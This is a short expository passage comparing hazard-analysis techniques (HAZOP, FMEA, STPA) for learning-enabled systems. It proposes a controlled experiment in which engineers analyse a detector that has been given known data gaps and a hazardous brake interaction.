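*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes HAZOP as easier to carry out and clearer to communicate than STPA. This claim is part of the paper's argument for a new HAZOP variant, and it is based on an earlier publication rather than a new test.

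Controlled experiments on safety analysis are feasible. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA on conventional software, with measures that included effectiveness, efficiency and ease of use. A neural network would suit such an experiment even better, because researchers can give it known weaknesses. For example, they could train a detector without images of wheelchair users or unlit roads, then randomly assign 30 engineers to FMEA, HAZOP or STPA, ten to each, and give them all the same documents and 20 hours each. The researchers could then count how many of the hidden weaknesses each engineer found and measure how far the lists within each group agreed. They would also need to include a dangerous interaction, such as an emergency brake that interrupts lane changes, because a test with only data gaps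 could put STPA at a disadvantage.
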